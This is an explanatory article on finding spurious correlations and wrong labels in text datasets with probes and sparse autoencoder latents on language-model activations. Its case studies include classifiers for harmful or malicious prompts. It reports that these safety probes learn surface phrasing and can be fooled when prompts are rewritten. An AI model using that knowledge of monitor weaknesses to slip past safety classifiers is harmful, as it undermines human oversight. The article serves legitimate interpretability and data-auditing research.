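# Finding Spurious Correlations and Wrong Labels in Text Datasets with Probes on Language Model Activations

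## Dataset faults, probes and sparse autoencoders

In a labelled text dataset, each text has a label, such as "spam" or "not spam". Engineers train classifiers on these datasets and researchers use them to test language models, so a fault in the data affects the classifiers and the test results. Two common faults are spurious correlations, where a property unrelated to the task correlates with the label, and label noise, where labels are wrong. One way to look for either fault is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on a language model's activations, which are the vectors of numbers the model computes as it processes the texts. Researchers also train probes on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits each activation vector into parts that a person can often name.

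### Both faults in one small dataset

Suppose an online shop has its staff label 1,000 customer messages "complaint" or "other", and they give each label to 500 messages. Most of the complaints came through a web form, which adds the customer's order number as the last line, while most of the other messages came by email. As a result, 480 of the 500 messages labelled "complaint" end in an order number, compared with 20 of the 500 labelled "other". The order number predicts the label, though a complaint without one is still a complaint. The staff also mistook 30 sarcastic complaints ("Three weeks for one lamp, wonderful service") for praise and labelled them "other", and they mislabelled ten more messages through inattention.

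*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, formally defines a task as a mapping from input features to a target. The relevant features are those that solve the task in the intended way, and a correlation between the target and any other feature is spurious, however strong it is. The shop's order numbers are a "sampling-induced" case, because the correlation comes from how the shop collected its messages. If complaints everywhere contained more exclamation marks, that correlation would be "world-induced", and it would still be spurious for a task meant to recognise complaints by their content. A spurious correlation is a property of the data, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on one.

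Statisticians use "spurious" differently, to mean a correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed the machine-learning literature and found very few papers that use the causal sense. Researchers instead judge a correlation by whether it is relevant to the task, whether it generalises to new data, whether a human would use it, or whether it does social harm. These tests can disagree. Order numbers will generalise as a predictor of complaints for as long as the shop keeps its form, but they are irrelevant to the task. Relevance is the test that matters when checking a dataset, because the aim is to find out whether the label records what it was meant to record. Statistics alone can't settle this, because someone has to say what the label was for.

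Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, list subjective tasks, tired or inattentive annotators and thin guidelines as causes of label noise. They had several language models relabel 160 texts from each of four factual-consistency datasets. Where the models disagreed with the original label, two experts chose the correct one without seeing either answer. By this count, between 6.2% and 21.2% of the original labels were wrong. Nobody rechecked the texts where the models agreed with the original label, so the count misses any errors they shared. Other benchmarks appear to have fewer errors. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) cites an earlier audit that found an average of 3.4% wrong labels in ten popular test sets, which was still enough to change the ranking of models.

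### Why held-out accuracy misses them

People usually check a classifier by measuring its accuracy on data set aside at random before training. The shop's held-out messages come from the same form and the same inbox as the rest. A rule that labels a message a complaint whenever it ends in an order number is right for 960 of the 1,000 messages, so it will also be right for about 96% of a random held-out part. If the shop then closes the form and takes everything by email, where one message in ten of either kind ends in an order number, the rule will correctly label only a tenth of the complaints and nine tenths of the other messages. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 50%.

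*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example of shortcut learning with images. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify by location, so it did well on new images with the same arrangement but dropped to chance when the shapes were moved. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels all fit the original data, so a test set from the same source could not show which rule the network had learned. The same problem occurs with probes on text. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes for harmful prompts scored above 98% on held-out data but did far worse on unseen collections of harmful prompts. Simple word-count classifiers did nearly as well as the probes on the held-out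 data.

Held-out data can also fail to reveal systematic label errors. If the shop's held-out sarcastic complaints are also labelled "other", a classifier that mistakes sarcasm for praise is scored as correct on them. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of 400,000 labelled documents, reports that labels are wrong in the same way across all three splits of the data. A model trained on them learns the wrong convention and applies it with high confidence. Confident learning, a standard technique that flags a label when a model's predicted probabilities disagree with it, therefore misses these errors, and the auditors concluded that only human review could establish the error rate.

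### Activations and dense probes

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector, often several thousand numbers long, that sums the outputs of the layers so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. Part of each layer moves information between tokens, so the vector at the last token can reflect the whole text.

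A probing classifier, in the definition of Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, predicts some linguistic property from a model's internal representations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version for image networks. They compared probes to thermometers, because a probe takes a reading at one place in the network and leaves the network unchanged. With two classes the probe is usually a logistic regression. For an activation vector x it computes

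p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

where p is the estimated probability that the label is 1 (here, "complaint"). The product w·x multiplies each number in x by its own weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. Training looks for the w and b that minimise

average of [−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ × penalty(w)

over the training texts, with y the label, 0 or 1. The bracket grows large when the probe is confident and wrong. The penalty, or regularisation, holds the weights down: an L2 penalty adds up their squares and shrinks them all, while an L1 penalty adds up their absolute values and drives many of them to exactly zero. Some restraint is necessary, because a probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred examples can fit almost any labelling. Alain and Bengio warned that the readings of such an overfitted probe would be meaningless. Researchers usually try several values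 of λ and keep the one that does best on validation data.

A dense probe, meaning one trained on the full vector, finds whatever direction separates the labels. In the shop's data, that direction would mix dissatisfaction with order numbers, and reading the probe's weights does not help to separate the two. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) explain in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that a model can pack more features into its activations than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, and that there is no reason for any single coordinate of the residual stream to match a feature.

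### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the packing. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, who released a large open collection of them for Google's Gemma 2 models, give the two equations, here with shorter symbols:

f = σ(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

The encoder matrix E turns the activation vector x into a much longer vector f. Each entry of f is the activation of one latent. The decoder matrix D adds up the directions that belong to the active latents and so rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the original; b and c are learned constants. The function σ keeps the entries of f non-negative and mostly zero. In Gemma Scope it leaves a value alone if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent, and otherwise replaces it with zero. Training minimises

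‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in f)

so the network has to reconstruct x well from few latents. The length of f is the SAE's width, and the average number of active latents per token is its L0. Gemma Scope's widths run from about 16,000 to about a million. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, went up to 34 million on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. Their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Whatever an SAE fails to reconstruct is lost to a probe that uses only its latents.

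The SAE trains without labels on activations from general text. Researchers hope its latents will match properties a reader would recognise, as with one of Templeton and colleagues' latents, which responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Many papers call the latents "features", but Lieberum and colleagues distinguish the two terms because a learned unit may not correspond to a real feature. To find out what a latent responds to, researchers commonly have a language model write a short description from examples. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, supplied ten random phrases that activate the latent and ten that do not.

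### Choosing latents by difference in means

An SAE with 131,000 latents needs a shortlist. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compute for every latent

d = | mean activation on texts labelled 1 − mean activation on texts labelled 0 |

and keep the k latents with the largest d. They then train a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on those k latents alone, which makes a sparse probe. Gurnee and colleagues had earlier used the same score to shortlist individual neurons, and they too refitted a logistic regression on the ones they selected.

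The table works the rule on three invented latents, with activations at the last token of four complaints and four other messages.

| What the latent responds to | Complaints | Mean | Others | Mean | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order numbers | 6, 5, 0, 5 | 4.0 | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Dissatisfaction | 3, 0, 4, 1 | 2.0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Names of shops | 7, 9, 8, 8 | 8.0 | 8, 9, 7, 10 | 8.5 | 0.5 |

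With k = 2, the rule keeps the latents for order numbers and dissatisfaction. It drops the shop-name latent, the most active of the three, because that latent is about equally active in both classes. Order numbers rank above dissatisfaction, which the label was supposed to record. This is a problem for someone who wants a good complaint detector, but it is the kind of result someone looking for faults in the data wants to find. The rule is also crude because it ignores spread and scores each latent alone. A latent with large, erratic values can therefore outrank one with small, reliable values, and near-duplicates can fill the shortlist.

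Researchers often use the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a latent or a probe separates the classes. It equals the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counted as half. Four complaints and four other messages make 16 pairs. The order-number latent is higher on the complaint in 12 pairs and ties in three, so its AUC is 13.5/16, or 0.84. The dissatisfaction latent gets 0.75. The shop-name latent gets 0.375, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because it tends to be slightly higher on the other messages. AUC needs no cut-off between "complaint" and "other", but it treats the labels as correct. A high AUC for order numbers is therefore evidence that they track the label, but it doesn't show whether they should.

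### Two ways to inspect a dataset

Latents can help identify which texts in a dataset to inspect. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained a classifier on latents to recognise harmful prompts, then read the prompts in the dataset that activated the latents that mattered most to the classifier. For each of their datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues took the 128 latents with the largest difference in means, trained a probe on each latent alone, and had GPT-4o describe the best one. If the description has no evident connection with the label, the next step is to count how often it fits the texts under each label. The description may be wrong. For example, a latent that picked out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". To look for wrong labels, one reads the texts on which latent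 and label disagree. In the shop's data, these would be messages filed under "other" on which the dissatisfaction latent is strongly active, and they might include the sarcastic complaints.

The other procedure needs no SAE. A researcher trains a dense probe on the labelled dataset, applies it to every token of a large general corpus, and reads the highest-scoring tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues did this with 2.8 million tokens of the Pile, a public collection of varied text. They averaged the score for each distinct token and left out tokens that occurred fewer than ten times. If the shop's probe scored strings of digits highest, the researcher would discover the order numbers.

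However, a dense probe gives only one score per token, and a strong feature can hide a weaker one. In a post about the study, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, its lead authors say they believe the corpus check would miss a fault represented only by the second or third most relevant latent, but they give no example. They also found latents considerably quicker to work with, largely because the website Neuronpedia already hosts descriptions and examples for many SAEs.

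Latents and dense probes can both rank texts from either the labelled dataset or an outside corpus, and the choice affects what a reader can find. Texts from the labelled dataset come with their labels, so a reader can spot wrong ones and count how often a suspicious property occurs in each class. But these texts also share the dataset's accidental patterns. If every order number in the shop's data follows the words "Order ref.", a reader cannot tell from the top messages whether a latent responds to the number or to the words. An outside corpus breaks up such pairings, but it has no labels to check and may contain little relevant text. The examples that Templeton and colleagues display for each latent come from an outside corpus, drawn from the 20 texts in the SAE's own dataset that activate it most. They found that latents become less specific at weaker activations, so top examples can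 make a latent look more specific than it is, which is one of several doubts about relying on them.

### 113 datasets and one layer

Several of the best-documented cases use the setup of Kantamneni and colleagues, who assembled 113 two-class datasets. The tasks include telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, spam from ordinary text messages, human writing from ChatGPT's, and front-page headlines from other headlines. The researchers read Gemma-2-9B's activations at layer 20, where dense probes did best, and only at the last token of each text. They trained probes on up to 1,024 examples. The test sets had at least 100 examples and averaged 1,945. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, with widths of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million. The researchers set k to 16 for probes that people can read and to 128 for performance. The sparse probes used an L1 penalty, and the dense logistic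 regressions used an L2 penalty. On average, the sparse probes did not beat the dense ones.

Most of the descriptions come from a single SAE, with a width of 131,000 and an average of 114 active latents. The group repeated its main performance comparisons on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, but inspected datasets with only one model. One commenter on the authors' post objected to the fixed layer, arguing that a feature that a few latents capture well at another layer may be spread across many latents at layer 20. This would hurt a sparse probe more than a dense one. Someone replied that this could favour dense probes somewhat, but expected the difference to be small.

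The choice of the last token matters more for finding faults. The end of a text directly affects the activations at that token, but a property of the opening sentence appears there only if the model has carried it forward. Jiang and colleagues instead take each latent's maximum over all the tokens of a text, as Bricken and colleagues do in some of their experiments. The maximum picks up a property wherever it occurs but does not record its position.

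## Academic formatting requests in synthetic data on harmful prompts

Bricken and colleagues published their note on latent-based classifiers in October 2024 and asked readers to treat it like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. They wanted to know whether a classifier trained on SAE latents could tell harmful biology requests from harmless ones as well as a dense probe could. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several synthetic sets and one set they called "human". They read activations from the middle layer of two models, a small 18-layer transformer and Claude 3 Sonnet, and added more biology text to the SAEs' training data so the latents would cover the subject in more detail.

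Classifiers trained on latents and on raw activations performed about equally well. Latents did slightly better on synthetic prompts when the researchers took each latent's maximum over all tokens, though later work with better pooling for dense probes reduced this kind of advantage. The researchers recommended raw activations where performance matters most. The stronger argument for latents was that people can read them, and the note's main example of this is a fault in its own training data.

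### How the pattern came to light

One latent was often among the most important to classifiers trained on synthetic data. It had a large negative weight, so its activity pushed the prediction towards "harmless". It activated on text that specified the format of an academic publication, such as "use 2000 words and italics for headers". These instructions have no obvious bearing on whether a request is harmful.

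The latent fired on 10 to 15% of prompts in the first three synthetic sets, and a strong majority of those prompts were harmless. The classifier was trained on data like the first set, so using the latent would have helped it classify its training prompts.

This is a much weaker predictor than the order numbers in the shop's data. Suppose a set has 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and the latent fires on 30 of the harmful and 90 of the harmless. A prompt that activates it is harmless three times out of four, but the latent is silent on 880 of the 1,000 prompts. If one only records whether it fires, its AUC for picking out harmless prompts is

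0.5 + (90/500 − 30/500) / 2 = 0.56

A search that tests latents one at a time could easily miss this latent. A logistic regression can still give it a large weight because it adds evidence that the other latents lack. However, a large weight doesn't necessarily mean that a latent is important. The weight multiplies the latent's activation, so a latent with small activations needs a large weight to have any effect. This is one reason to count how often a latent fires as well as check its weight.

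Formatting requests really were more common among the harmless prompts, but the correlation was spurious for the task. The label was supposed to record what a person was asking for, and asking for italic headers doesn't make a dangerous request safe. According to a footnote in the paper, a model might sensibly associate academic style with innocuous conversations. Perhaps real users who want 2,000 words with headers are mostly students with harmless questions. In that case the correlation would be world-induced, but still spurious.

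The third set is the second set translated into other languages and encodings, so it inherited whatever pattern the second contained and is not an independent confirmation. But if the latent fires at a similar rate on the translated prompts, it probably responds to the formatting request itself and not just to certain English words.

### Removing the latent and retraining

To check how much the classifier depended on the latent, Bricken and colleagues set the latent's activation to zero on every prompt and retrained the classifier. Retraining lets the classifier use the other latents instead, so any remaining drop in performance comes from information that they could not replace. Performance fell on the first three synthetic sets but not on the fourth and fifth, and it did not change on the human set.

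Removing a latent for dangerous content would also make the classifier worse, so a fall in performance does not by itself reveal a fault. The differences between the sets are more informative. The latent helped on the sets where it was associated with harmless prompts and contributed nothing on the human ones, as we would expect if the pattern came from the way the synthetic prompts were made. But the human result may also have arisen because those prompts seldom included formatting requests, in which case the latent would rarely have fired and removing it could not have mattered much. A better test set would contain many formatting requests, equally common in both classes, and removing a spurious latent should improve performance on it.

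In a further experiment, the authors confirmed that both the latent classifier and the dense probe relied on the pattern.

Removal can also miss a shortcut, as Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found with classifiers for malicious prompts. Fomin combined 18 datasets, trained a classifier on all of them, and then retrained it with each dataset left out in turn. For each latent j, the study computes a retention score

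r = smallest value of (weight of j without dataset i) / (weight of j with all datasets)

over all the datasets i. A latent with r near 1 keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. Fomin called a latent a shortcut if its score was below 0.5, meaning that it lost more than half its weight, or changed sign, when one particular dataset was absent. By this rule, 14 of the 50 latents with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B. The share is sensitive to the cut-off: it ranges from 14% at a threshold of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

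Removing all 14 shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, which Fomin attributes to other latents carrying overlapping information. So a classifier can perform just as well without a suspicious latent and still use the same spurious pattern through other latents. Bricken and colleagues' result is easier to interpret because performance fell, which means the remaining latents could not fully compensate.

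Fomin's results also show the limits of counting how often latents fire. Of the 50 latents, 29 fired at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones. Six of these were shortcuts and the other 23 were stable. A lopsided count shows that a latent tracks the label in the combined data, but not why. Leaving out whole datasets helps find the reason when several are available, but it is less useful if they all share the same fault, as Bricken and colleagues' first three synthetic sets did.

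Zeroing a latent does not clean the data either. Bricken and colleagues trained another classifier on the residual, the part of each activation vector that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and were surprised that it did about as well as classifiers trained on the latents or the full vector. They suggested that the SAE underestimates its latents' activations and so leaves traces of each one in the residual. A dense probe trained on the full vector would still have access to those traces and to the formatting pattern. Removing latents can repair a particular classifier, as other researchers have attempted with gender in occupation biographies, but it does not change the prompts or labels.

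### The comparison with raw activations

Bricken and colleagues concluded that latents "seem particularly well suited" to finding spurious correlations in labelled text. They thought the model's neurons were probably the next best option, though less specific and harder to interpret. They added that word counts are easy to interpret but miss high-level abstractions.

Their actual comparison used neither. They took the single dimensions of the activation vector with the largest weights in the dense probe, and read the examples on which those dimensions fired. The pattern they found this way had much less influence on both classifiers than academic formatting did. This is evidence that latents are easier to read than single dimensions, but it is only weak evidence about the dense probe, which combines all the dimensions.

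A small example shows how far the two can differ. Suppose activation vectors have two dimensions and the probe's weights are 3 and 4.

| Text | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| C | −3 | 5 | 11 |

The second dimension has the larger weight, but it ranks the texts C, B, A, while the probe ranks them A, B, C. Someone reading the top examples for the second dimension would start with the text the probe scores lowest.

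There is also a more general reason to distrust single dimensions. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, point out that every part of a transformer reads from and writes to the residual stream through a matrix that can take any values. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust all the matrices to match, and have a model that computes exactly the same function with completely different coordinates. If R is the rotation, a dense probe's weights w and an activation vector x become Rw and Rx, and

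(Rw) · (Rx) = w · x

so every text keeps its score. The L2 penalty stays the same too, because a rotation doesn't change the length of w. The dimension with the largest weight, however, will usually be a different one with different top examples. Reading it means reading the result of an arbitrary choice of axes.

Without preferred axes, a feature should spread over many coordinates, with about 1/√d of its magnitude in each, where d is the number of dimensions. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, that is 1/64, or less than 2%. A latent has its own direction in this space and can combine the contributions from all the coordinates, as can a dense probe.

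Real models do not fit this picture perfectly. In a model with 1,280 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 dimensions with extreme values. They tentatively attributed these values to Adam, the standard training algorithm, because it rescales the update to each weight separately and so gives the existing axes a special role. Models they trained with built-in random rotations performed essentially as well, so the special axes appear to be a side effect of training. A dimension can therefore have extreme values without representing a concept that a reader would recognise.

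Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) are more optimistic about raw dimensions. In *The Signs Were Always There*, they report that the signs of these dimensions can reveal what a text is about. But they identify a concept with a set of dimensions that agree in sign, which is again a pattern across many coordinates. Neurons would have been a stronger baseline than residual-stream dimensions, because a model applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons some significance.

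Kantamneni and colleagues raised the same problem about another part of the note. Bricken and colleagues had built a dense baseline for whole prompts by taking the maximum of each raw dimension across tokens. This method did poorly when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it on 60 datasets. They also objected that the note's performance results came from a single dataset, which they could not access.

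### What a fair comparison would involve

A fair test would let the dense probe use its own direction, most simply by ranking the training prompts by the probe's full score and having someone read those at the harmless end. Formatting requests might well show up there. Suppose a harmless topic adds 4 points towards "harmless" and a formatting request adds 2. Prompts with both would score 6 and rank above prompts with the topic alone, so the harmless end would be full of formatting requests. In practice, many other cues would also affect the order, and the reader would have to notice what the prompts at that end had in common. A latent makes this easier by grouping prompts that share one property.

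The dense probe could also be used to score an outside corpus, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with the Pile. They averaged scores for each distinct token, which is less suitable here because a formatting request spans several words, most of them common. Reading the highest-scoring passages in full would be more likely to reveal the requests.

The comparison should also include word counts, since "italics" and "headers" could easily appear on a list of words that are unusually common in harmless prompts. Such a list would help less with the translated set. Wang and colleagues showed that much can be learned about a probe without an SAE. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something benign while keeping the grammar and length. Probes still labelled most of the rewritten prompts malicious, and their accuracy was only 8 to 37%. When GPT-4o also rephrased the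 benign versions of two of the datasets, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of malicious prompts. To use this method, a researcher must already suspect something, because they have to decide what to rewrite and what to keep.

Comparing a probe with a classifier that sees only the text can also indicate how much the probe detects beyond the wording. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) used this control on XSTest, a set of prompts in which alarming words occur in both the safe and the unsafe class. The best text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.728, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes. On prompts from another source, the text classifier got 0.640 and the probes got 0.669 to 0.840, so one model's probe lost nearly all of its advantage. A small gap suggests that surface patterns could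 explain the probe's success, and the text classifier's largest weights may help identify them.

The closest thing to a field trial is a March 2025 report on probes for harmful intent by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team. They took harmful prompts from the HarmBench dataset and harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset. One of the latents that best separated the two seemed to respond to question marks. The team then found that the harmful prompts were all instructions, while the Alpaca prompts included some questions. They standardised the formatting before training their final probes, which helped both the dense and the sparse probes.

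Counting question marks would have revealed this fault, but someone would have had to think of doing it. Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed it with dense probes alone, unless they had read through the data. Elsewhere in the same report, they thought they could plausibly have found such faults without SAEs, given more time. If the main benefit of latents is speed, an experiment should be able to measure it by giving people the same dataset and the same number of hours with latents, dense-probe rankings or word counts, and comparing how many real faults each group finds.

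## Final punctuation and text length in public datasets

The question marks in Smith and colleagues' data came from pairing harmful and harmless prompts written in different styles. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in other people's published datasets. In one, the last character of a text largely predicted the label. In three other tasks, text length seems to have predicted it almost perfectly.

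### Full stops at the end of ChatGPT's texts

One of the 113 tasks is to tell human writing from ChatGPT-3.5's. Subhash and Josh, the study's lead authors, first described it in a post about a two-week research sprint. Sparse probes had a clear advantage on this task when there were few training examples, and a single latent reached an AUC of about 0.80. Subhash and Josh found that this latent marked whether the last token of a text was a full stop, which was true of far more of the AI texts than the human ones.

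The fault probably explains some of the sparse probes' advantage. A dense probe has to learn a useful direction among about 3,500 numbers, which is hard with a handful of examples. A sparse probe with a full-stop latent on its shortlist can learn the shortcut almost immediately. Such fast learning is usually a strength, but here it was a reason to check the data.

The full paper reports a similar latent, number 105150, in a smaller SAE. It has an AUC of 0.816 and fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues then counted the most common final tokens under each label. AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and human texts were more likely to end in a space. The spaces may be left over from how the human texts were collected or split.

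Suppose latent 105150 recorded only whether a text ended in a full stop. By the same arithmetic as for the formatting latent, an AUC of 0.816 would then mean that the share of texts ending in a full stop was about 63 percentage points higher for AI texts than for human ones, for example 85% against 22%. The real gap may be somewhat different because the latent's strength also varies from text to text.

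GPT-4o described this latent as responding to "statistical or numerical data and measurements". Someone who read only that description might have concluded that ChatGPT quotes more figures than people do, and might not have checked because the conclusion is plausible. Counting the figures in the texts under each label would have tested it.

Results posted on Hugging Face suggest that the problem affects more than one model. They cover the same tasks with the smaller Gemma-2-2B and an SAE with 32,768 latents. On the ChatGPT task, the top latent has an AUC of 0.820. Using 16 latents raises the AUC to 0.867 but leaves accuracy at 78%. The files don't describe the top latent, so it may respond to something other than full stops. However, it is also among the 16 latents selected for each of the fake-news and clickbait tasks, as one might expect if it responds to punctuation or layout.

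How much the final full stop helps a classifier depends on which part of the text the classifier uses. Kantamneni and colleagues truncated long texts from the left, keeping at most 1,024 tokens, so their probes' input always included the real ending. One full stop would help much less if a probe averaged over all the tokens of an essay. A simple test would be to strip trailing spaces and closing punctuation from every text, retrain the probe and measure how far its AUC falls.

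### Finding the full stops with a dense probe

In a later post, Subhash and Josh say they at first thought they could have found such faults only with SAE probes. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, suggested running an ordinary logistic regression probe over tokens from the Pile as a sanity check. They were surprised that this worked too.

The paper lists the ten tokens with the highest average scores. At least six contain a full stop, usually next to a quotation mark or a bracket. The top entry is the marker that opens every text. Nothing comes before it, so its activations are always the same and its score gives no information about the dataset. The third entry is a capital Q, which has no obvious explanation. A reader would have to disregard these two entries but would easily notice the full stops.

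The list covers only half of the pattern because it leaves out the lowest-scoring tokens, which probably include the spaces that ended many human texts. The check shows that a dense probe can reveal the fault, but the researchers ran it after learning from the latent what to look for, so it doesn't show how long someone without that hint would have taken to notice the fault.

The authors worry that this check would miss a weaker feature, which the ChatGPT task can illustrate. Suppose the probe had also learned that ChatGPT often writes formulaic closing sentences, and that it gave 6 points to words typical of such sentences and 3 points to a full stop. Words like "overall" and "conclusion" would then rank highest, and full stops might rank hundreds of places lower. With latents, the full stop could still be second on the shortlist, with its own examples.

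A researcher can partly get around this without an SAE. Once they have found the stronger pattern, they can drop texts until it is equally common in both classes, train a new dense probe and repeat the check. If the first pattern is a legitimate part of the task, dropping texts only helps find other patterns and does not correct the dataset. This method also takes another round of work for each pattern, whereas a shortlist of latents shows many patterns at once.

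Text length would be harder to find with this check, even if it were the strongest pattern. The full stop is a single token, so its scores stay together when they are averaged for each distinct token. Length isn't tied to any particular token, and the average for a common word would mix its scores near the start of a document with those near the end.

### Numbers in headlines and questions that begin with "why"

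Kantamneni and colleagues sorted the best single latents for selected datasets into groups. They called five latents besides 105150 "potentially spurious".

| Task | Latent | Description, shortened | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines from Trump's presidency | 22915 | Dates and percentages in political or historical contexts | 0.812 |
| Headlines from Obama's presidency | 10555 | Strings of numbers | 0.782 |
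| Questions about causes | 89524 | Questions, especially with "Why?" | 0.947 |
| Questions about belief states | 113152 | Words for status or condition in technical or medical texts | 0.638 |
| Questions about the duration of events | 18897 | Questions about cost or quantity | 0.876 |

The headline latents may not be spurious. A mention of 2012 in a headline is fair evidence of when it appeared, and so of who was president, but a percentage has no obvious connection with either. One could distinguish the two cases by counting years and other numbers separately under each label.

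The descriptions could also be wrong, since GPT-4o described the full-stop latent in terms of numbers too. The paper's two example headlines, which come from a related task about front pages, both end in a full stop. If the use of final full stops changed between the two presidencies, a punctuation latent could separate the headlines by date. This is speculation, but counting the final tokens would test it in seconds.

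The correlation between "why" and the label for questions about causes comes partly from the label's meaning, because people often use "why" to ask about causes and will continue to in new data. But if the label is meant to mark questions that require causal reasoning, it should also apply to "What made her leave?", which a probe that relies on "why" may miss. The latent for cost and quantity may work similarly, because "how long" resembles "how much". A test set of reworded questions would show how much the probes depend on these forms.

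The belief-state latent's AUC of 0.638 is weak evidence of anything without the size of the test set. The latent was the best of 128 candidates, and the best of many useless latents will look better than chance. If the researchers had chosen it by its test score, and if the latents were independent, the best of 128 useless latents would typically reach an AUC of about 0.65 on a balanced test set of 100 texts, but only about 0.53 on one of 1,945 texts, the average size.

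Another case comes from Subhash and Josh's first post, where the task is to decide whether a character trait, such as "childish", fits a short story. They ran the best latent over five million tokens of the Pile and found that it seemed to fire on computer code. They considered whether code might resemble the task because each part has to follow logically from the last, but thought this was too far-fetched. Nobody has explained why the latent predicts the label, and a researcher can't work out from a description such as "code" what to count in the dataset.

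### One latent and three news topics

GPT-4o described latent 106376 as responding to mathematical or programming notation, but Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it separates texts by length. It was the best latent for four tasks. One of these, a set of moral scenarios, is named "isshort", so its label is probably meant to record length. The latent's AUC of 1.000 on this task is then evidence that it tracks length, not a sign of a fault in the dataset, though short and long scenarios may also differ in other ways.

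The other three tasks come from AG News. According to Labelbox's *AG News Dataset*, the dataset combines the titles and descriptions of news articles on four topics: world news, sport, business, and science and technology. Each topic has the same number of texts. The three tasks are binary and numbered 0, 1 and 2, which suggests that each separates one topic from the rest. Latent 106376 has AUCs of 0.990, 0.988 and 0.991 on them.

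These three scores can't all come from ordinary splits of the same texts. To see why, call the topics A, B, C and D, and write P(A>B) for the chance that the latent is more active on a random text from A than on one from B, counting ties as half. If the "rest" contains the other three topics in equal numbers, then

AUC for A = [P(A>B) + P(A>C) + P(A>D)] / 3

AUC for B = [P(B>A) + P(B>C) + P(B>D)] / 3

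P(A>B) and P(B>A) add up to 1, so sports and business stories, for example, can't each nearly always be longer than the other. Each of the other four terms is at most 1, so the two AUCs add up to at most 5/3 and their average is at most 0.83.

A probe can also use a latent in reverse, assigning a text to the topic when the latent's activation is low. The same limit applies to any two tasks that both use the latent in reverse. With three tasks and only two directions, at least two tasks must use the latent in the same direction. The AUCs of those two tasks can average at most 0.83, but the published AUCs for all three tasks are about 0.99.

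The fault probably came from how the binary tasks were built, not from differences in length between news stories on different topics. All three tasks may have used the same comparison texts, which may have been much longer or shorter than the rest. Or the texts under the two labels may have been processed differently, for instance by truncating only one group. Kantamneni and colleagues allowed texts of 5 to 1,024 tokens, so a large difference in length was possible.

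This is an inference from the scores, and how the tasks were built still needs checking. The package's PyPI page, *SAE Probes Benchmark*, explains how to run the tasks but not how the researchers built them. Anyone with the data could test the inference by printing the lengths of the texts under each label. The paper credits the AG News tasks to the makers of SAEBench, a standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. It also credits them with one task on Amazon reviews and three on programming languages, which should be checked the same way.

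The 113 tasks are now part of SAEBench, and *Shaped SAEs* (2026) uses them to compare new kinds of SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found them the most reliable of the SAEBench tests it audited. The audit checked, among other things, whether repeated runs agree and whether the scores distinguish one SAE from another. Tasks whose classes differ in text length could easily pass these checks, because the difference is there on every run.

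The AG News fault probably matters little when comparing SAEs by their average score. If it inflated accuracy by ten percentage points on all three tasks, the average over 113 tasks would rise by less than 0.3 points. Chanin estimates that two single runs with one latent must differ by 0.4 points before the difference is reliable. The fault matters much more if someone uses one of these tasks to argue that a model has a latent for sports news.

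### Checking the final token, length and word counts

Simple classifiers that use no activations would have revealed most of these patterns. A classifier based on the final token records how often each token ends a training text under each label, then uses those proportions to score the test texts. In the shop's data, such a classifier would have an AUC of 0.96 if it treated all digits alike. On the ChatGPT task, a similar classifier should perform nearly as well as latent 105150 if that latent only detects full stops.

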